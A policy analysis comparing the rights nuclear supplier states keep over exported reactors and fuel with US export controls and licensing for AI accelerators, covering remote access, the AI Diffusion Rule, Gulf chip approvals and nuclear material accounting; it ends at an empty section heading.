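# Nuclear supplier-state rights as a model for overseeing exported AI chips

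## What nuclear suppliers keep rights over, and what a chip exporter wants to know

A country that exports nuclear reactors or fuel, called the supplier state, usually keeps the right to know where they are after delivery, to approve or refuse their resale and certain uses, and to have inspectors check them. In some circumstances it can demand them back. The host state, where the goods are used, accepts these terms as a condition of supply.

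Since October 2022 the United States has increasingly restricted exports of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The controls mostly concern which chips may leave the country and who may receive them. Once a chip is running in a foreign data center, the US government has few regular ways to learn how it is used. Nuclear suppliers have worked on a similar problem for decades, so their rights are an obvious place to look for ideas. How much those rights would help depends on what a chip exporter wants to know.

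### How a civil reactor makes weapons material

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily when a neutron strikes it, releasing energy and more neutrons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which seldom splits in an ordinary reactor. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so a plant has to enrich the uranium first, usually by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. A bomb needs roughly 90 percent. The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, and enriching uranium to 4 or 5 percent takes well over half of the separating work needed for a bomb, so a country with a civil enrichment plant is some way towards a weapon, whatever its intentions.

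Bombs can also be made from plutonium. In any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, some uranium-238 atoms absorb a neutron and decay over several days into plutonium-239, whether or not the operator wants it. A large power reactor makes about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb.

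The plutonium leaves the reactor in spent fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and waste too radioactive to handle without shielding. To extract it, a country has to reprocess the fuel, which means cutting up the rods by remote control, dissolving them in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. Reprocessing also has civil uses, because plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel. But it is a large and distinctive industrial step between a power reactor and a bomb, so a supplier that controls it has a good deal of control over whether the plutonium ends up in a weapon. Unusually frequent refuelling is also a warning sign that an inspector can notice, because plutonium is best for weapons if the fuel comes out after weeks or months instead of years.

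### How suppliers came to keep rights

American civil nuclear exports began in earnest after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed cooperation with other countries. The original US agreements with Canada and Taiwan date from 1955 (Kerr and Nikitin 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). Under such agreements, the buyer promised to use what it received for peaceful purposes, and the United States could often check that it did. After its founding in 1957, the IAEA gradually took over most of this checking, which is called safeguards. Safeguards consist of the accounting, reporting and inspection that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

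In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it (a form of water that slows neutrons). India separated the plutonium in its own plant. It had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the reactor was not under international inspection. The two suppliers had shipped only the means of making plutonium, and India produced the dangerous material after delivery.

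Seven supplier states then began meeting in London in 1975 to agree common export terms. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 members now follow shared, non-binding guidelines. The US Congress also passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the act made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a condition of cooperation for countries without nuclear weapons, let Congress review export licences, and provided for halting exports if a country tested a nuclear device or violated its safeguards.

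U.S. law now requires an agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, meeting nine nonproliferation conditions, before any significant civil nuclear export. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 such agreements in force. For a comparison with chips, the most important feature of the conditions is that they cover what the partner makes with the exported goods as well as the goods themselves. The partner needs American approval to reprocess fuel that the United States supplied, or any other fuel it has irradiated in an American-supplied reactor. If the partner explodes a nuclear device, the United States may demand the return of the equipment, the material and any plutonium that the partner made with them.

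### Accelerators, training runs and remote access

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. A cluster is a group of accelerators, often thousands of them, connected by fast cables so that they work as a single machine. AI developers need clusters because a modern model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and finding good values for them takes a vast amount of arithmetic. The computer uses the current weights to make predictions about a batch of data, measures the errors, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. It repeats this with new batches, up to millions of times. The whole computation is called a training run. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference, and each use takes far less computation than a training run.

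The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the most common kind of model a good approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with one trillion weights, all of them active for every token, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens.

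Export officials also need to measure the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so without multiplying by bits, the measure would depend on which length the seller chose to quote. BIS measures a cluster by adding up the TPP of its chips. Because TPP is a rate, while FLOP counts the total operations performed, a high TPP shows that a site could carry out a large training run, but not whether anyone has done so.

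*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Both are slow, expensive processes that need scarce equipment and yield something with peaceful and harmful uses. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because a chip is where the process happens and so corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to the uranium. For a supplier, a reactor is probably an even closer match. The exporter delivers a machine, and the host uses it to turn its own material into a product the exporter never shipped, which was Canada's position in 1974.

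The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to who operates the machine. A reactor's operator has staff on site and fuel in the building. The accelerators in an AI cluster have to be close together, or at least have very fast links, because they constantly exchange intermediate results throughout a training run, but the developer can be anywhere. An engineer in one country can send code and data over the internet to a rented cluster in another, watch the run and download the finished weights, without owning or even seeing a chip. This remote access is how cloud computing ordinarily works.

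For a long time, US export law did not restrict renting out computing capacity. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this policy to a January 2009 BIS opinion that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, a position the agency reaffirmed in 2014. A company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore often rent one in a third country. On November 19, 2026, a new BIS regulation, the remote-access rule, narrowed that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo,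 including China.

### A data center with 50,000 accelerators

Suppose a company in a host state on good terms with the United States has imported 50,000 H100-class accelerators and installed them in one data center. It rents them to customers at home and abroad. The American firm NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022. Newer chips are much faster, which is one reason to track TPP as well as the number of chips.

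NVIDIA lists the H100's peak 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training seldom uses sparsity, and without it the peak is about 990 trillion operations per second, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Multiplying 990 by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most countries, provides an independent check. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the cap at 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is also about 15,800 per chip.

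| | One accelerator | The whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, FLOP per second | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 5 × 10^19 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 790 million |
| Maximum power draw, accelerators only | 700 watts | 35 megawatts |
| FLOP in a day at 40 percent of peak | 3.4 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The last row assumes that the accelerators average 40 percent of peak speed, because they spend some time waiting for data and for each other. Large training runs commonly achieve between a third and a half of peak speed. At 40 percent, the site could train the trillion-weight model described above in about 70 days.

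A site this size would have used up a country's entire cap under the Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered to double the cap for governments that signed an agreement aligning their export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The remote-access rule has a far lower threshold of 12 million TPP, which is about 760 of these accelerators, or 1.5 percent of the site.

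### Five facts about a training run

"Visibility" into foreign training can mean several things, and a measure that provides one may be useless for another. A supplier state might want to know:

1. where the chips are;
2. who uses them;
3. how much computation they do;
4. what kind of work it is;
5. what model results.

The location of the chips is the most basic of these facts. If all 50,000 accelerators are where the importer said they would be, then nobody is using them in a secret facility elsewhere, and the site can perform at most about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a day. Location therefore sets an upper limit on the third fact but does not settle the second. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction and so avoid checks that depend on tracing hardware.

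Finding out who uses the chips means looking past their owner to its customers, and sometimes past them too, since a renter may be a subsidiary or a reseller. BIS has begun asking licence applicants about users, in a January rule that opened the way to some chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The list doesn't show what those users do with the chips. Two customers might each rent 20,000 accelerators, one to train a model for three months and the other to run a chatbot.

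The amount of computation is easier to measure than its purpose. Electricity use gives a rough estimate of the amount, and the operator's billing records give a better one. But 10^26 FLOP of training and 10^26 FLOP of inference can produce similar meter readings. The UN board considers tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the cables between chips, which could report energy use and communication patterns to an outside party, but acknowledges that they could not verify what the chips are computing. Communication patterns do help distinguish training from inference, since a classic training run keeps thousands of accelerators in step for weeks, but newer training methods make the difference less clear. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which is inference, before the computer uses the scores from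 those attempts to adjust the model's weights. Chip monitoring therefore has no warning sign as dependable as a reactor that refuels too often.

The resulting model is what a supplier state ultimately cares about, and it is the hardest of the five to observe. The size of a training run indicates only loosely what the model can do. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities with far less computation than the leading general models use. Examining the model directly would require access to it, and even then, the UN board judges that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party.

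A trained model can also be moved from the place where it was trained. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. For some reprocessing requests, the 1978 act requires American officials to give foremost consideration to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the other country could turn the material into a bomb. That is a reasonable requirement for plutonium, which has to go through a reprocessing plant before it can be used in a bomb. A trained model is ready to use as soon as the training run ends, so a supplier state that wants warning would have to learn the second, third and fourth facts before or during the run.

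## Choosing between a treaty-style agreement and export licence conditions

A supplier state that wants to learn about AI training on its exported chips must decide whose promise to rely on. In a treaty-style agreement, the host government makes the promise. Under an export licence, the exporter makes it, often together with the buyer, and the host government may play no part. US nuclear law combines an agreement between governments with individual export licences. US chip controls consist almost entirely of licences.

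### The nine conditions of a nuclear agreement

Kerr and Nikitin call a Section 123 agreement a congressional-executive agreement, meaning that the President concludes it under a statute and Congress reviews it. It is not a treaty in the American constitutional sense, which would need a two-thirds vote of the Senate. It sets the terms on which nuclear trade may take place but does not oblige anyone to trade.

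The statute is in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. Slightly simplified, these are the nine conditions for a partner without nuclear weapons:

1. Safeguards stay on everything the United States transfers, and on any plutonium or enriched uranium used in it or made with it, for as long as the partner controls them, even if the agreement ends.
2. IAEA safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of the partner's peaceful nuclear activities, including those with no American content.
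3. The partner uses nothing transferred, and no material made with it, for nuclear explosives, research on them or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may require the return of transferred items, and of material made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
5. The partner passes nothing to unauthorised people or to other countries without American consent.
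6. The partner keeps the material physically secure.
7. The partner obtains American approval before it reprocesses or enriches the material, or alters plutonium, highly enriched uranium or irradiated fuel in form or content.
8. The partner stores separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places that the United States has approved in advance.
9. If the partner uses sensitive American nuclear technology to build its own plants or make its own material, all of these conditions apply to the results.

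Most of the list concerns what the partner may do. The United States learns how the partner uses American goods mainly through the safeguards in the first two conditions, which require the partner to keep accounts and admit inspectors. The approval conditions also provide some information, because a partner that wants to reprocess fuel has to describe its plans to get permission.

Negotiators can add to the nine minimum conditions. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) required the country to bring into force an Additional Protocol, a further agreement with the IAEA that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The UAE also gave up enrichment and reprocessing. The President can exempt an agreement from a condition if including it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims. Congress passed a separate law in 2006 exempting cooperation with India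 from some of the requirements.

### From negotiation to delivery

The State Department negotiates the agreement with the Energy Department's technical help and consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports, also gives its views. The State Department then writes an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, in which it compares the text with each of the nine conditions and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. A classified annex summarises the relevant intelligence. The President must also determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not put it at unreasonable risk.

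Congress has 90 days of "continuous session" to review an agreement that covers significant nuclear trade: 30 for consultation with the foreign affairs committees and 60 for formal consideration. According to Kerr and Nikitin, weekends count, but days when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution do not. If Congress adjourns its final session, the count starts again. An ordinary agreement can take effect after the 60 days unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it, while an agreement with a presidential exemption needs a joint resolution in favour.

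To block an ordinary agreement, Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so opponents would in practice need two-thirds of each house. Until 1985 the two houses could block one by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. Congress has sometimes restricted cooperation through separate legislation instead. It approved the 1985 agreement with China but barred export licences until the President certified that China would use the items peacefully, and it suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and cooperation could begin that March.

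Even with an agreement in force, each export needs a licence or other authorisation. The NRC applies criteria that largely repeat the nine conditions, and the executive branch must judge that the export would not harm American security. The United States can therefore stop individual shipments without ending the agreement.

Some decisions have to wait until years after delivery, and American law provides for these through "subsequent arrangements". If a partner wants to reprocess American-supplied fuel, for example, the Secretary of Energy publishes a finding that the arrangement would not be inimical to American security, and waits at least 15 days before it takes effect. Reprocessing also requires a report to Congress. The first test came in August 1978, when Japan asked to send spent fuel to Britain. In 2010 an arrangement with India set procedures for operating two new reprocessing plants,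 so the original agreement did not have to cover every plant in advance. Under the arrangement, American officials could inspect and receive information about physical protection.

Under the Energy Department's Part 810 regulations, the Secretary of Energy can also authorise American companies to share reactor designs, operating information and training with countries that have no Section 123 agreement. Having an agreement is still one factor in the Secretary's decision, and the department bases its list of more lightly regulated destinations mainly on these agreements.

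### The reach of American chip controls

Chip exports have no equivalent of Section 123. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to list controlled items and require licences for them. The licences can cover the original export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and a transfer within a foreign country. BIS can attach conditions to these licences without asking the host government.

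The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim these powers over goods made abroad with American technology. NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and many never enter American territory. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) counts more than a dozen rules of this type. The rule for advanced chips originally applied only to certain destinations, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule.

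Like the chip rule, the ninth nuclear condition is meant to give a supplier a say over what others make with its technology. But a nuclear partner agrees to that condition, while the chip rule applies whether or not the factory's host country accepts it.

American controls also continue to apply to a chip after delivery. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, store, finance or service a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a data center owner who ignores strong warning signs may be breaking American law. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, an exporter paid $140 million in a July 2025 settlement over violations that rested on this broader definition. Sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the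 companies operate, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to enforce a legal claim over a foreign company from Washington. It can fine companies with American business, cut others off from future supplies, and put pressure on their governments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) restricted remote access and also introduced licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents can avoid these requirements if they meet reporting terms. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

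Of those five countries, all but Malaysia have Section 123 agreements in force. The United States has negotiated the terms of nuclear trade with their governments, but for chips it has imposed requirements on them and threatened consequences if they do not cooperate.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to build a worldwide system out of licences was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions based on the buyer's country. The requirement was meant partly to give the US government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips.

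Companies from the United States and 18 listed allies could generally buy without a licence if they signed a certificate. It committed them, among other things, not to rent outsiders, without BIS authorisation, enough computing power to train a model above the rule's control threshold. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained under strict controls. For buyers in all other countries, Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that each could import up to 1,700 H100-class chips without a licence, while orders of up to 320,000 required the buyer to qualify as a "validated end user" under strict security terms. Other buyers in these countries shared their country's cap.

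The rule asked governments for much less than a Section 123 agreement does. A government could have signed an agreement to double its country's cap, but companies could import chips without one. Information would have come from exporters' notices, licence applications and buyers' promises. The allied companies' certificate was a one-time document, so it alone would have shown little about what they trained afterwards.

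The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in a press release on May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. GAO later accepted that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. BIS had not sent Congress the instruction. The formal rescission in November 2026 also removed the rule's controls on exports of model weights.

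### The Gulf approvals and the withdrawn draft

With the Diffusion Rule set aside, the Trump administration negotiated individually with some large buyers and their governments. It announced AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. That November, Commerce authorised sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The announced terms, as quoted by Morgan Lewis, were "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the approvals also came with pledges to invest in American AI.

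Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions what the companies must report, how often, or whether the reports cover training. American law generally keeps licence information confidential, and no statute requires the government to publish a proliferation assessment of a chip deal. By contrast, the text of the UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement is public, and Congress reviewed it before the agreement took effect.

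In early 2026 the administration considered making the government-to-government part standard. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported a draft rule that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. Shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received a fairly light review. According to TrendForce, a market research firm summarising Bloomberg's reporting, the host government would have had to take part in the approval once a single company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. The United States would have approved such exports only to allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. The draft did not specify the size of those investments.

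Commerce sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on March 13. An American official told Freifeld of Reuters that it was only ever a draft. A former official quoted in *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to pursue global AI dominance and protect national security. Three days after the withdrawal, the department invited American companies to propose packages of AI technology for export (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). The November rule did not revive the idea of formal terms with host governments for very large orders.

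### How the two instruments compare

| Instrument | Who decides in Washington | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Section 123 agreement | The President, after review by Congress | The partner government and the United States |
| NRC export licence | The NRC | The exporter |
| Subsequent arrangement | The Secretary of Energy | The partner government |
| BIS export licence | BIS | The exporter, and the buyer through licence conditions |
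| Foreign direct product rule | BIS | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip |

Licences have a clear advantage in speed. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the November rule on the 15th, and it took effect on the 19th, before the public comment period. Nuclear agreements take longer even after negotiations end. In Kerr and Nikitin's list, Singapore's took about four and a half months from signature to entry into force and Thailand's just under six, but Mexico's took four and a half years and Turkey's nearly eight. NVIDIA can release several generations of chips in that time. An agreement would therefore need to define the chips it covers by performance and let officials update the figures, much as subsequent arrangements let officials deal with new reprocessing plants.

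The strongest reason to accept the delay is that an agreement binds the host government. BIS could use a licence to require the operator of the 50,000-accelerator site to name the customers behind its largest jobs, and could withhold the next shipment if the operator refused. But the host country's privacy law might forbid the disclosure, or its officials might quietly discourage it. Morgan Lewis notes that some customers in China may be unable even to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them. A government that has signed an agreement can change its law, order the operator to report, and be held responsible if the operator lies.

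An export licence can require the buyer to admit American inspectors to its data center, but they cannot inspect it without permission from the host country's government. Nuclear agreements obtain that permission in advance, mostly for the IAEA. A chip agreement would have to do the same for whoever inspects data centers, since no international agency now has that job.

Most Section 123 agreements run for 30 years and can often be renewed, and the duty to keep safeguards on American-supplied material can continue after they end. The law behind chip licences may last just as long, but the detailed rules can change between administrations or during one. A data center operator in the Diffusion Rule's middle group would have prepared for a compliance date, seen the government abandon the rule two days before that date, and then waited 18 months for the formal repeal. Operators are unlikely to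 build costly reporting systems for requirements they expect to disappear.

Congress can review a nuclear agreement before it takes effect, but most chip export decisions reach Congress only after they are made, if at all. Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November rule. Members of both parties have proposed giving Congress a veto over some chip sales. That would add a check on the executive branch without placing any obligation on the host government. To obligate the host government, Congress would have to make an agreement a condition of large exports, as it did for reactors.

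An agreement would secure the host government's help in obtaining training logs, though it would not guarantee that officials in Washington see them. Where the host already cooperates, or where an American company runs the site, licence conditions may provide much the same information sooner.

Who operates the chips could matter as much as the legal form. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American companies run cloud services for customers in countries that are not close allies, because the companies can check identities, keep records of basic usage and cut off access. It argues that selling the chips outright gives up "both visibility and control" at the border. That overstates the loss of legal control, since American export controls still apply to the chips abroad, but it is fair to say that American companies lose sight of the computer's records.

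### The case for the nuclear model

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars members from exporting nuclear material without IAEA safeguards. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following its safeguards. Excluded states could buy the chips if they later complied.

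Belfield argues that chips should in some ways be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three, based in the United States and allied countries. The controls would also affect very little of the chip trade, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Stockpiling helps a buyer only briefly, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. This may be the strongest part of the argument, because it gives the supplier some leverage after delivery. A state that broke its promises would miss the next generation of chips, even if the supplier could not seize the ones it already had.

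States might also join to protect themselves. A government that regulates large training runs at home would not want developers to move to a "compute haven" with no rules, so it would have reason to withhold chips from one. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title recalls President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, puts more weight on what members would receive. Under its proposal, members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and work together to keep outsiders from undercutting the rules.

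Reliable access might be especially attractive now. In June 2026 the US government required the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees. A licence system gives a host government no such guarantee. A chip agreement could offer one in exchange for reports and inspections, but it would have to go further than a Section 123 agreement, which permits supply but does not guarantee it.

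Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, that it might look like an unfair division between countries, and that China might see it as hostile. He replies that existing export controls already create these problems, while an agreement would at least give excluded states a way in. This reply is weaker for the large importers he has in mind, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have since obtained chips through individual approvals without joining any such scheme. He also judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, but BIS's decision to single out five countries for their diversion risk suggests that it now takes the problem more seriously.

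### The case against it

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. A nuclear agreement can forbid military use because inspectors can count the material and check whether it has been diverted to a recognisable purpose. A general AI model might help a hospital and a cyber unit on the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the same coding skill helps both attackers and defenders, so a promise to use chips "peacefully" would mean very little.

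An agreement could limit quantities instead of judging purposes. Nuclear law also uses numerical thresholds. The 60-day congressional review applies to agreements covering reactors above five thermal megawatts, and some storage rules apply to uranium enriched above 20 percent. But the amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given AI ability. Officials would have to keep revising a limit on the size of training runs, and might disagree each time.

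Critics also object that private companies build and own most AI infrastructure. IFP compares the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 with about $305 billion that two US government lenders could provide over six years for projects of every kind. Governments can make promises about private businesses, as Japan has done for its privately owned nuclear utilities. The harder problem is that a government may not want to burden an industry it is competing to attract. IFP expects many countries to resist dependence on American technology and thinks Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between the United States and China.

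The most serious objection is that trained models spread as software. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a British and American government assessment it took full control of the target in none of 41 software-attack tasks, compared with about 20 for the most capable closed models. Although Kimi K3 was well behind, once its weights are public, no chip agreement or condition on a chip sale can recall them or stop them from spreading. An agreement might still reveal that a large training run was under way before there was a model to release, which is the information a supplier state wants. The objection is therefore stronger against Belfield's hope of preventing proliferation than against using an agreement to obtain information.

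The United States could also negotiate only a limited number of agreements. IFP says that the UAE's AI agreements took a year of intensive high-level work and that American officials could not repeat the effort across dozens of markets at once. One possible compromise, based on the Part 810 system, is to keep licences as the general rule and give easier terms to countries with agreements. The United States could then reserve negotiations for hosts with very large sites, as the withdrawn draft would have done. However, the draft's threshold of 200,000 GB300s was probably too high for this purpose. The site with 50,000 H100-class accelerators, which are much slower than GB300s, is big enough for a large training run but falls far below the threshold, so its host government would not have had to promise anything.

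## How nuclear suppliers track material after export

Most of a supplier state's other rights depend on good records, because it can't refuse a resale it never hears about or demand the return of material it has lost track of. Every site keeps accounts of all its nuclear material, and the host state reports them to the IAEA. Some suppliers also keep a separate account with each host, covering only the material on which they have a claim.

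### Balancing the accounts at one site

A host state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", places where the operator can measure everything that goes in and out. In Australia, operators report movements and stocktakes to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), which reports on each area to the IAEA, as ASNO's *Output 1.1* describes.

The operator starts from the inventory it measured at the last stocktake. It adds receipts and subtracts shipments, which gives the amount that should be on site. (A reactor operator also has to allow for material that the reactor makes or uses up.) About once a year the operator stops work, cleans out the equipment as far as it can, and measures what is actually there. Any difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

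MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − measured closing inventory

Suppose a small reprocessing plant reports these figures for a year. The right-hand column gives the standard deviation of each measurement, which is roughly how far the measurement tends to be off.

| | Plutonium, kg | Measurement error, kg |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 200 | 1.0 |
| Receipts | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Shipments | 950 | 1.9 |
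| Closing inventory | 246 | 1.2 |

The MUF is 200 + 1,000 − 950 − 246 = 4 kg. If the four errors are independent, the error in the MUF is √(1.0² + 4.0² + 1.9² + 1.2²), or about 4.7 kg, so measurement error alone could explain the 4 kg gap. In another year, the same plant might appear to have gained a few kilograms, again with no material diverted.

The IAEA judges how much a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", its term for enough material for one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235). If inspectors at this plant investigated every MUF above 7.7 kg, measurement error alone would cause a false alarm in about one year out of 20. But if someone stole 8 kg over the year, the MUF would still fall below the threshold almost half the time. At a plant ten times the size with equally good instruments,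 the error would be 47 kg, nearly six significant quantities, so inspectors at large plants also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

National totals are even less precise. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025), Japan's stock of separated plutonium fell from 44.5 to 44.4 tonnes during 2024, although Japan separated no plutonium and used none as fuel that year. Radioactive decay probably explains some of the fall, because one plutonium isotope has a half-life of only 14 years, and rounding may exaggerate the fall. But rounding to the nearest tenth of a tonne can conceal 50 kg, or six significant quantities, so a supplier needs figures for each site to tell whether any plutonium is missing.

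### Following a claim through mixed material

A supplier cannot learn from the IAEA's accounts what has happened to its material. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) explains that IAEA inspectors do not check material by country of origin or by which supplier has a claim on it. The IAEA also keeps its data confidential unless the parties agree to share them.

Australian uranium might go to Canada for conversion into a gas, to Britain for enrichment and to Sweden to become fuel. At each stop the plant may mix it with uranium from other countries, after which nobody can pick out the Australian atoms. Suppliers deal with this by attaching their claims to quantities in an account. Material that carries such a claim is "obligated" to the supplier, and the operator records a code for each batch showing which countries have claims on it. A batch can be obligated to several countries, as when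 uranium is mined in Australia and enriched in the United States.

When an operator mixes batches of the same material, it applies the principle of equivalence. If it adds 100 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium to a store that already holds 300 tonnes of the same kind, any 100 tonnes in the store can count as Australian-obligated. The substitute must be of the same quality, so an operator can't transfer an obligation from enriched uranium to an equal weight of depleted uranium, the material left after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235.

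Enrichment and irradiation change the material, so tracking it requires the principle of proportionality as well as equivalence. Under proportionality, a supplier's share of what goes into a process becomes its share of everything that comes out. If a quarter of the uranium entering an enrichment plant is Australian-obligated, so is a quarter of the enriched product and a quarter of the depleted uranium. Likewise, if a quarter of the fuel in a large reactor is Australian-obligated and the reactor makes 200 kg of plutonium in a year, 50 kg of that plutonium is added to Australia's account.

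Companies can also exchange obligations without moving any material. Suppose one company has 50 tonnes of Australian-obligated natural uranium in France, and another has 50 tonnes of unobligated natural uranium in Canada. They can swap the obligation codes and save the cost of shipping. Governments normally want to approve these exchanges, because a swap can remove a supplier's claim from a country where the supplier most wants one, even though the total amount of obligated material stays the same.

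Under these rules, a supplier such as Australia can keep the full amount of its claim through years of processing, but it can't identify any particular drum of material as Australian.

### Australia's accounts

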